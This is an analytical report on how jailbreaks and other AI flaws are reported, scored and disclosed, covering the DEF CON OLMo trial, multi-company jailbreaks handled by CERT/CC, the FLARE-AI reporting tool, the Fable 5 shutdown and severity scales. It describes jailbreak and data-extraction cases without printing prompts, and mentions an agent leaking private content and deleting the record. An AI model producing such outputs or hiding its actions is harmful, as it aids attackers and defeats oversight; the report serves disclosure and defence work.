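Even a reproducible failure may not be worth reporting, because AI models are expected to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where it is valuable to report an easy way to get any email through but of little use to report that one spam email got through. At the other extreme, some outputs are unacceptable even once. If the company and the finder disagree about where a failure falls in this range, the company can say it has nothing to fix, and a deadline won't resolve the disagreement.

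### The DEF CON trial

In August 2024 the organizers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out the framework that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, along with a filter for harmful requests. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

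The event defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's documented intent and scope, so participants had to show that OLMo had not behaved as documented. A panel from the model's safety program judged whether each problem was significant, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had given an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. This frustrated hackers who were used to software, where one working exploit is enough to prove a vulnerability. The panel compromised by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a wider failure. But people could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer kept going, learned to gather evidence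 of wider failures, and earned $2,350.

Some of the problems were easy to correct. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had made an ordinary configuration mistake by connecting the filter to OLMo more permissively than intended. Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. OLMo's documentation could be read as supporting that use, so the panel changed it to rule out legal advice. This warned users who read the documentation, but the model would go on giving the same answers. The change resolved the flaw under the event's definition, although few customers would accept it as a fix from a software company.

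The trial shows that people outside a company can learn to produce good flaw reports, but it had advantages that a large provider would struggle to copy. The panel sat in the same room as the participants and could coach them. McGregor and colleagues, who ran the process they were assessing, compare judging each report to a small peer review and say that software alone would not have been enough. The event's system also recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. A provider could check its own logs in the same way, but only if the tester gave up her anonymity by saying which account she had used.

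### What counts as fixed

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can train the model to refuse it or block it with a classifier. But the model usually still contains the knowledge the jailbreak exposed, and a different prompt may elicit it.

This difference mattered in the best-known embargo on an AI flaw. On August 30, 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues told OpenAI that they could get ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, including personal information. They waited 90 days, the period Project Zero had made familiar in software, and published on November 28. They warned that blocking their method would not fix the underlying weakness, which was that the model had memorized the data. A company can block one method within 90 days, but removing memorized data may require training a new model, so the embargo could not ensure that the data was safe from other methods.

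Blocking can still be worthwhile. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded in nearly half of tests on GPT-3.5. After researchers released the prompts, its success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5 percent, probably because of safety patches. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a small add-on to an open Gemma model cut the success rate of three known attacks from 100 percent to zero.

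A model that refused everything would also pass that test, so a fix has to leave harmless answers alone. *PatchBench* (2026) provides confirmed jailbreak failures for measuring the unintended harm that repairs inside a model cause. It leaves out borderline answers because they make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Companies that receive reports from the public can't leave those out. The DEF CON panel often had to decide whether an answer was harmful at all.

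For a jailbreak, "fixed" has to mean that the success rate has fallen below some level without making the model unacceptably worse for other users. Anthropic used such a rate when it described its fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon had reported. A deadline would work better if the provider and the finder agreed on the level in advance. Otherwise, with a 90-day deadline, the provider could truthfully announce a fix on day 89 and the finder could still get the forbidden answer on day 91.

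The next update may also undo a fix. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and found that robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but that Fable 5.1 lost most of the gain. In the Gemma study, attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7 percent against Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent against Gemma 4, although three runs per model were too few to establish the differences firmly. Software engineers guard against this problem by keeping a test for each bug they fix and running it before every release. Providers could do the same with reported jailbreaks. Outsiders would find it harder, because users often can't see which version of a model they are using.

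If an update undoes a fix, a responsibly published method becomes useful to attackers again. The Gemma results suggest that this risk is modest for exact prompts, since only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of successful attacks carried over from one generation to another. But the DeepSeek jailbreak did survive a new release, which is another reason to publish results without the prompts.

### One flaw, several companies

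The same jailbreak can work on models from companies that share no code. In 2025 the CERT Coordination Center handled two such jailbreaks at once. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), one affected eight chatbots and the other seven, and each worked with almost the same wording across chatbots. Kuszmar reported the first.

CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X, which it listed as the company behind Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. Giving X the center's usual 45 days would have delayed publication until May 23, 78 days after the first notices. Whenever a finder or coordinator learns late that another company is affected, either that company gets too little time to respond or the flaw stays secret for longer than planned.

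The public note says that various companies changed their services but doesn't name the companies. Six of the seven companies it lists gave no statement. DeepSeek, the seventh, responded that the finding was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. Readers therefore can't tell from the note which chatbots are still affected.

Getting many companies to respond is difficult even when the flaw is more like a conventional bug. *Whisper Leak* (2025) described a side channel, a flaw that exposes information indirectly. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the flaw by the end of August, Mistral deployed fixes in September, and Microsoft did so in October. Other companies declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers waited about five months for the companies that were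 willing to act, then published in November.

Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a hypothetical 5 percent chance of leaking the details during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23 percent with five recipients and 76 percent with 28. So a finder might reasonably give full details to some companies and only a warning to others.

Some testers do not tell developers about the flaws they find. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes getting past safeguards on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies were not told because the general approach was already public, yet the paper withholds the exact prompts in case they help attackers. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because prompts that are too useful to publish would presumably also be useful to the companies. In software, someone who finds a familiar type of bug in a new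 product still reports it, since the company has to fix that particular bug.

### When the harm is in the answer

A software vulnerability typically lets an attacker steal data, alter it or stop a system from working. A jailbreak may do none of these things, so many companies treat it differently. Piao and colleagues found that all nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports about it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about them. Overall, 36 percent of the companies had no reporting channel, compared with 8 percent of those that provide models.

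Google's policy excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. OpenAI said that some model problems cannot be "fixed directly". Google's first reason makes sense if security is meant to protect users from one another, but a jailbreak may endanger people who don't use the chatbot at all. If a criminal gets help writing ransomware, the victims might be patients at a hospital that has never dealt with Google.

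This also weakens the deadline, because a provider's customers mostly lose nothing when a stranger jailbreaks the chatbot they use. Pressure on the provider has to come from bad publicity or governments instead.

Piao and colleagues found that seven companies updated their policies on AI flaws in 2023 and at least 20 did so in 2024. The updates usually set out which reports the companies would accept.

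### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, sets out a flaw-reporting system designed for AI. The co-authors came from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and the institute that houses CERT/CC. Longpre and Appel summarize the system in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

They want testers to use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, the report should also state how often they appear in response to relevant prompts, because an engineer who tries a prompt only once may see a refusal. Testers would follow rules of engagement, such as avoiding harm to users and protecting their privacy.

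Providers would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A tester could report anonymously and stay in contact while the provider worked on the flaw. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the proposal also calls for protection from lawsuits and punitive account bans.

The most ambitious idea is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who could help, including model developers, app makers, hosting sites and government agencies. The center would tell the public about flaws after a delay, decide how long to wait for sensitive ones and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) supports the idea and describes how organizations could subscribe to reports. For example, Meta might subscribe to every report tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government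 agency to every report about cybersecurity.

A center that could set a single disclosure date would be an improvement when five companies each want a different one. But it could not make any of them fix the flaw, and its files would be an attractive target for attackers. CERT/CC already does some of this work for AI, so expanding it may be quicker than founding a new body.

### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, a tool for sending the reports, and released it as a demonstration on July 1, 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling out forms to notify a dozen organizations of one flaw could take a tester a day or more.

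Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they differ widely. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine offer some route to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other bodies. The number of required fields ranges from four to about 20. Recipients told the researchers that they need to know whether a finder has already published the flaw or is about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question. A company using one of the other forms could plan a three-month fix without knowing that the finder intends to publish within days.

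FLARE-AI takes the reporter through eight steps. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions appear later. Only six fields are required, but the reporter can fill in up to 30. At the end, she can download the report or choose recipients from a list the software suggests. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the report.

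The 49 experts who advised on the design came from 32 organizations and had different priorities. Testers wanted a short form, while the companies receiving reports wanted detail. Academics asked for separate ratings of the harm to individuals and to society, because a chatbot's flattery may be trivial in one conversation but serious across millions. The form's designers also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to require an admission of wrongdoing, which matters to reporters whose testing may have broken a provider's terms.

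At launch, the tool could deliver reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a file and a list of recipients, and the tester had to send the file herself. Zhu and colleagues were working with more organizations to set up direct delivery. Longpre and colleagues don't yet have evidence that the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Security researchers warned during the consultation that near-identical reports might flood the system. If FLARE-AI succeeds, it could make this problem worse by sending each report to a dozen companies. At DEF CON, 200 reports kept a panel busy for two days. FLARE-AI also lets a finder state when she plans to publish, but the companies that receive her report have not agreed to work to that date.

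### Evidence that is illegal to keep

People who report software flaws prove them by attaching evidence, but doing the same for an AI flaw may be a crime if the evidence is child sexual abuse material. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave people reporting flaws guidance on this. Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

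FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start so that nobody uploads it by accident. If the answer is yes, it stops the standard report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Child safety experts had recommended sending the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A separate report, with nothing illegal in it, would identify the model and note that there was a risk.

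Without the second report, the provider might not find out quickly that its model has a problem, but the report gives it very little to work from. An engineer who repeats the test to confirm the flaw or check a fix may create more illegal material. The software routine of reproducing a bug, fixing it and testing again can therefore fail completely here, and legislators would have to decide who may run the test.

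### The case that jailbreak reporting is broken

A month after FLARE-AI's release, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argued in AI Frontiers that outsiders still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Part of their evidence is that Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025 and received only an automated reply, though he had included redacted proof that it had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. At Google, he and Gleave found a thumbs-down button and a form for unlawful content, neither of which lets a tester describe a jailbreak method.

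They also object that OpenAI and Anthropic grade bounty reports themselves and impose confidentiality terms. These terms are especially awkward when a flaw affects several companies, because a tester who reports it to one may not know whether she is still allowed to warn the others.

Anthropic has a public form that accepts reports of universal jailbreaks on biological threats from anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons is therefore too strong in Anthropic's case. They praise Anthropic's separate program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement, lets testers publish once they have coordinated the timing, and allows them to tell other affected companies. So at least one provider already handles some jailbreaks much as a software company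 handles bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that US government pressure is the reason.

They ask providers to do four things now:

- Limit confidentiality to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that testers can publish a general account after a fix or an agreed period and can warn governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the standard by which they grade jailbreaks.
- Accept reports all year, on cyberattacks as well as on weapons.
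- Routinely share jailbreak data and defenses with one another.

Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over much of the work. It would grade reports, notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at once, and set a limited embargo. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its flaws, and pay bounties with the providers' money. The 2025 proposal did not have its center pay testers. Because the clearinghouse would rely on providers to fund the bounties, it would need firm guarantees that they couldn't cut off the money after an embarrassing report.

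The clearest objection comes from Google, which doesn't think disclosure programs are the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. Making a model that nobody can jailbreak is a long research project, and a 90-day deadline won't change that. Blocking a known technique is often much quicker, so a deadline is reasonable there. Google's argument also doesn't justify leaving a serious report unacknowledged.

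### A flaw that affects five providers

Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets five companies' chatbots to write ransomware on about 30 percent of attempts. The hypothetical timetable below compares what might happen if she reported it to the companies herself with what might happen if a coordination center forwarded her report to them.

| Day | Today's channels | Shared routing |
|---|---|---|
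| 0 | She finds the jailbreak and searches for five reporting channels. | She fills in one report, with her success rate on each model. |
| 2 | She sends four reports. The fifth company wants a confidentiality agreement, so she emails a contact there instead. | The center tries the jailbreak 20 times on each model, confirms it and notifies all five companies. |
| 10 | One company tries the prompt once, sees a refusal and closes the report. Another sends an automated reply. | One company answers that jailbreaks are outside its program. The other four start work. |
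| 30 | The first company blocks the jailbreak and tells nobody else how. | The first company blocks the jailbreak, and the center passes its defense to the others. |
| 90 | Two companies have blocked it. She publishes a summary without the prompt and hopes that the other three will act. | Four companies have blocked it. The center publishes a summary without the prompt and names the fifth. |
| 120 | An update undoes one of the fixes, and nobody notices. | The center repeats its test after the update and reopens the case. |

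The single form saves the tester some time, but the center's own test helps more. If the jailbreak works 30 percent of the time, the chance that 20 attempts on one model all fail is less than 0.1 percent, so a company can't easily dismiss the report after seeing one refusal. The common publication date also spares the tester from choosing between the interests of the company that fixed the flaw early and those of the companies still exposed.

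She could get part of this today by going to CERT/CC, as Kuszmar did. The center in the example also shares defenses, retests after updates and tells the public which companies have acted. It still can't force the fifth company to act. It would have to send 100 requests for ransomware to confirm the flaw, and without the companies' permission it would break the same terms of service as the tester.

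## Who judges how serious a jailbreak is? The Fable 5 case

A coordination center can confirm that a jailbreak works, but someone still has to judge how serious it is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one finding was, and for more than two weeks nobody could use Claude Fable 5. At the time, the AI industry had no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity.

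### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

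People almost immediately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. On release day Xander Davies, head of red teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had gotten malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with software tools. He called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Pliny the Liberator also claimed a jailbreak, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Anthropic denied that some of one researcher's examples had come from Fable 5.

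The finding that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios gives this sequence for Friday, in Eastern time:

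- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat".
- At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

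The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

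### Two ways to judge one finding

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because it gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also said Amazon's technique had worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which Fable 5 blocks as a precaution.

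Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on June 13, writing that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks thought it was hard to call a bypass that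 let people operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its output, whereas the administration was concerned with what the safeguards were holding back. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it doesn't matter much that GPT-5.5 can find the same vulnerabilities, because jailbreaking it gives access only to GPT-5.5's abilities. Someone who has found a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might be able to widen it. The UK institute had just done something similar, going from single answers to multi-step tasks in two days.

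But this worry applies to any jailbreak of a very capable model, and every model probably has some. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 paper in which Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If so, the existence of a jailbreak can't by itself justify withdrawing a model. The government would need a reason to think that this particular technique could be extended to tasks other models can't do, and neither Sacks nor the officials quoted by Axios gave one.

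Anthropic therefore has the better case on the finding as Amazon reported it, though it relies on its own tests and chose to show Moussouris the report. Its description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code, since Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk. The company said on June 30 that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. That is hard to reconcile with Davies's description of malicious answers and tool use.

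The fix may have done little to stop attackers. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could often get the same help from Opus 4.8.

### Who knew first

ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon told Anthropic before Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to officials. The public accounts don't give the date Amazon told Anthropic. Fable 5 had been out for two days when Amazon called the government, so Anthropic had little notice unless Amazon had tested the model before its release.

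Anthropic complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. According to AiNews, it also complained that the directive gave no specific details of the concern. These complaints could be true even if Anthropic had Amazon's findings, since it might not have known that those findings were what had alarmed the officials.

It is also unclear whether Amazon volunteered the finding. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to SiliconANGLE. But Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

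The two sides agree that Anthropic kept Fable 5 available on Friday after officials asked it to withdraw the model. It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to fix the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". But Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to agree on a solution. Anthropic could have paused access within 90 minutes, but it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in that time.

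The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon at the time, in a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection with the export controls.

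### Effects the tester did not choose

CERT/CC normally gives a company 45 days before publication, but Fable 5 was shut down three days after its release. Existing disclosure rules mostly cover when a finder may publish, and Amazon apparently hadn't published anything. The rules are much less helpful when a government hears of a flaw and acts before anyone has agreed on how serious it is.

How a finding reached officials may have mattered more than its content. On June 9, the UK institute publicly described what sounds like a more serious jailbreak, and SiliconANGLE initially suspected that this had prompted the order. Anthropic later attributed the order to Amazon's report. Amazon's finding was apparently narrower, but it reached cabinet level through the head of one of the world's largest companies.

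The consequences also reached people who had no part in discussing the report. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Amazon researchers wanted that. An independent tester would have even less influence over what a government did with her report, and might never be consulted.

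Reporting only to the provider no longer avoids this risk. In its June 30 post, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and to share its new safeguards so officials can test them independently. Someone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can therefore expect the government to learn of it. The promise doesn't cover whether Anthropic would pass on the tester's name.

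### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when it brought Fable 5 back. Anthropic had worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, starting at CJS-0 for findings that are only informational and rising from low severity at CJS-1 to critical at CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

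Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same, or only some of the outputs work | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
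| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain, which concerns skill in cyberattacks, and low on ease of weaponization, which concerns skill in using language models. For example, a jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use might still teach an experienced hacker something new.

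Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level, so a small capability gain that is easy to use can start at the same level as a large gain that is hard to use. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic can raise the computed level if the calculation seems to underestimate the real risk, but cannot lower it. It might raise the level because a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known one.

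The level is meant to guide how quickly Anthropic responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one criminals are using to devastate power grids or banks, the company says it will start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The Log4Shell examples

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging component Log4j. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic gives three versions of a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model to make it find Log4Shell.

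Two of them are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the attacker's capability gain is large. If the technique works only on Log4Shell, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. Anthropic could still raise the final level, because the discovery of a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of its reasons for doing so.

In the third version, someone uses the jailbreak today. The model gives the same answer, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if it works on the first try and is widely known. The rule against lowering a score applies only to adjustments within one assessment, so a later assessment can give a lower score based on the tools available at that time.

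Amazon's finding would probably get the same result as the third version. If every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit and several could find the vulnerabilities, the capability gain was about zero. None of the four axes measures the administration's main concern, which was how dangerous the model behind the safeguards is and whether someone could extend the technique. The scale, which Anthropic drafted after the dispute, thus largely reflects Anthropic's side of it, although the company says government feedback helped shape the draft. Anthropic could use its discretion to raise the level, but officials who disagreed with the company in June could not.

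### Providers that score their own flaws

Outside testers already complain about how providers grade their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers that even FAR.AI, which works with many providers, finds that "labs listen, but contest severity". Providers also decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

The floor offers limited protection against this. It stops a provider from overruling an inconvenient total, but the provider also assigns the scores behind it. Capability gain matters most because a zero on that axis ends the process, so a company that wanted to play down a report would only need to conclude that other tools could do the same thing.

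In a provider's defense, it knows its own model best and can often judge a report within hours. Scoring each axis separately also makes disagreements easier to resolve. In June the two sides argued over whether the jailbreak was "serious", which no experiment could settle. An outside laboratory with the prompt and the vulnerable code could, however, test whether Haiku 4.5 can write a particular exploit. A provider could therefore score a report provisionally and start work, then give an independent reviewer the material needed to check the score.

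### When other models set the baseline

When a provider has to choose which jailbreak reports to handle first, it makes sense to measure how much each jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide. Blocking a request does little good if the attacker can get the same answer from a search engine. But this comparison becomes a problem when the existing tools include other AI models with the same weakness.

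If a jailbreak gets five companies' chatbots to write ransomware, and nothing else available does it as well, each company could truthfully say that the other four provide the same help and score the capability gain at zero. But an attacker would still have five sources of ransomware, and would lose them all if the companies acted together. To avoid this scoring error, the scorer should compare the jailbroken model only with tools that the jailbreak does not affect.

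Weak safeguards at one company have a similar effect. In July, FAR.AI cheaply found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If such a model can also do a dangerous task well, a jailbreak that unblocks the same task on a better-defended model looks less severe. Judging severity this way may describe the immediate risk correctly, but it would reward companies for their competitors' carelessness.

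A jailbreak's discoverability score can also change, and the tester has some control over it. The score is zero while she keeps the jailbreak private and rises to the maximum when she publishes it. This makes sense because publication makes an attack more likely. But it also means that a provider that requires confidentiality keeps the severity scores of its own flaws lower. If a tester plans to publish in 90 days, the provider should also calculate the score for that date.

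### Harms outside the scale

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks. Jailbreaks that produce instructions for a nerve agent or help with scams involving no malware have no CJS level. The same four questions might work for weapons, but their weights would need to change, because a jailbreak that produces a single complete recipe for a dangerous virus is as narrow as possible and could still be catastrophic.

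0DIN, the bug bounty company, has a scoring system that covers more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes separate modules for harms including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produced, and these scores feed into a composite score from 0 to 10. The scores don't measure what an attacker gains, so a model that recites a long, familiar passage from a chemistry textbook could score well above one that supplies the single step an attacker was missing.

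Neither system fully accounts for where a model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can control a company's production systems than on a customer service chatbot. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading AI agents by the worst action they took, from level 0, where the agent does only what its user wanted, to level 6. An agent that sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of the message reaches level 6, because deleting the record makes the leak worse.

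The paper's fixed rules calculate the level from a log of the agent's actions. A panel of AI judges mostly agreed with the rules but tended to miss such escalating chains, which is a risk for any provider hoping to automate its scoring. The method also showed that one defense had allowed an action outside the agent's permitted scope, even though no attacks had succeeded by the usual yes-or-no measure. The method can grade only what an agent has done in a test or an incident, so it would complement an estimate of what a jailbreak makes possible.

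### What software learned from CVSS

Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies and governments have used CVSS as a shared scale for nearly two decades, but many security specialists think people relied on it too heavily. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA now bases federal repair deadlines on a decision framework called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization instead of CVSS.

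The main complaint about CVSS is that it measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether attackers are using the flaw or can reach the affected system. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System addresses the first gap by estimating the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can help organizations cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work.

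Some of this criticism applies less to jailbreaks. A hospital that uses CVSS has to choose among thousands of flaws in its software, and it can't tell from a high score whether a flaw matters in its own network. A provider runs its own chatbot and can block a jailbreak for everyone at once, so it needs the score mainly to rank its own work and explain its decisions to others. Capability gain also accounts for an attacker's alternatives.

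But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Providers are well placed to check, because the requests pass through their systems. A provider could search its logs for the technique and report how many accounts had tried it, without naming them. An outsider can't do this, so leaving actual use out of the axes wastes one of the few advantages of having providers do the scoring.

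Businesses that build a model into their own products would still have to consider what it can access. CVSS users were supposed to make similar adjustments for their own circumstances, and Resilient Cyber expects that most organizations won't make them for jailbreaks either.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November also follows the style of CVSS, according to Ferreira. Its criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes: capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization.

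The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. A common scale from this group should make it harder for one company to grade itself by unusually lenient rules. Competitors also have a reason to object if a rival calls a serious flaw minor. But all the companies benefit if the scale makes jailbreaks in general look less alarming.

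Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Amazon and Anthropic therefore had a way to exchange the finding in June, whether or not they used it, but they had no common measure of how serious it was.

Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent body maintain the scale, because people will doubt the credibility of companies that grade their own models. It favors OWASP, a group that publishes guidance on software security and is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, NIST and the National Security Agency. OWASP would at least bring governments and companies together, and with a single scale, testers would not have to translate between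 the systems of Anthropic, the Forum, 0DIN and others.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies might then agree among themselves on how to grade a jailbreak, but such an agreement would not have kept Fable 5 online in June, because the disagreement was with the government.

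## Do terms of service and account bans deter good-faith research?

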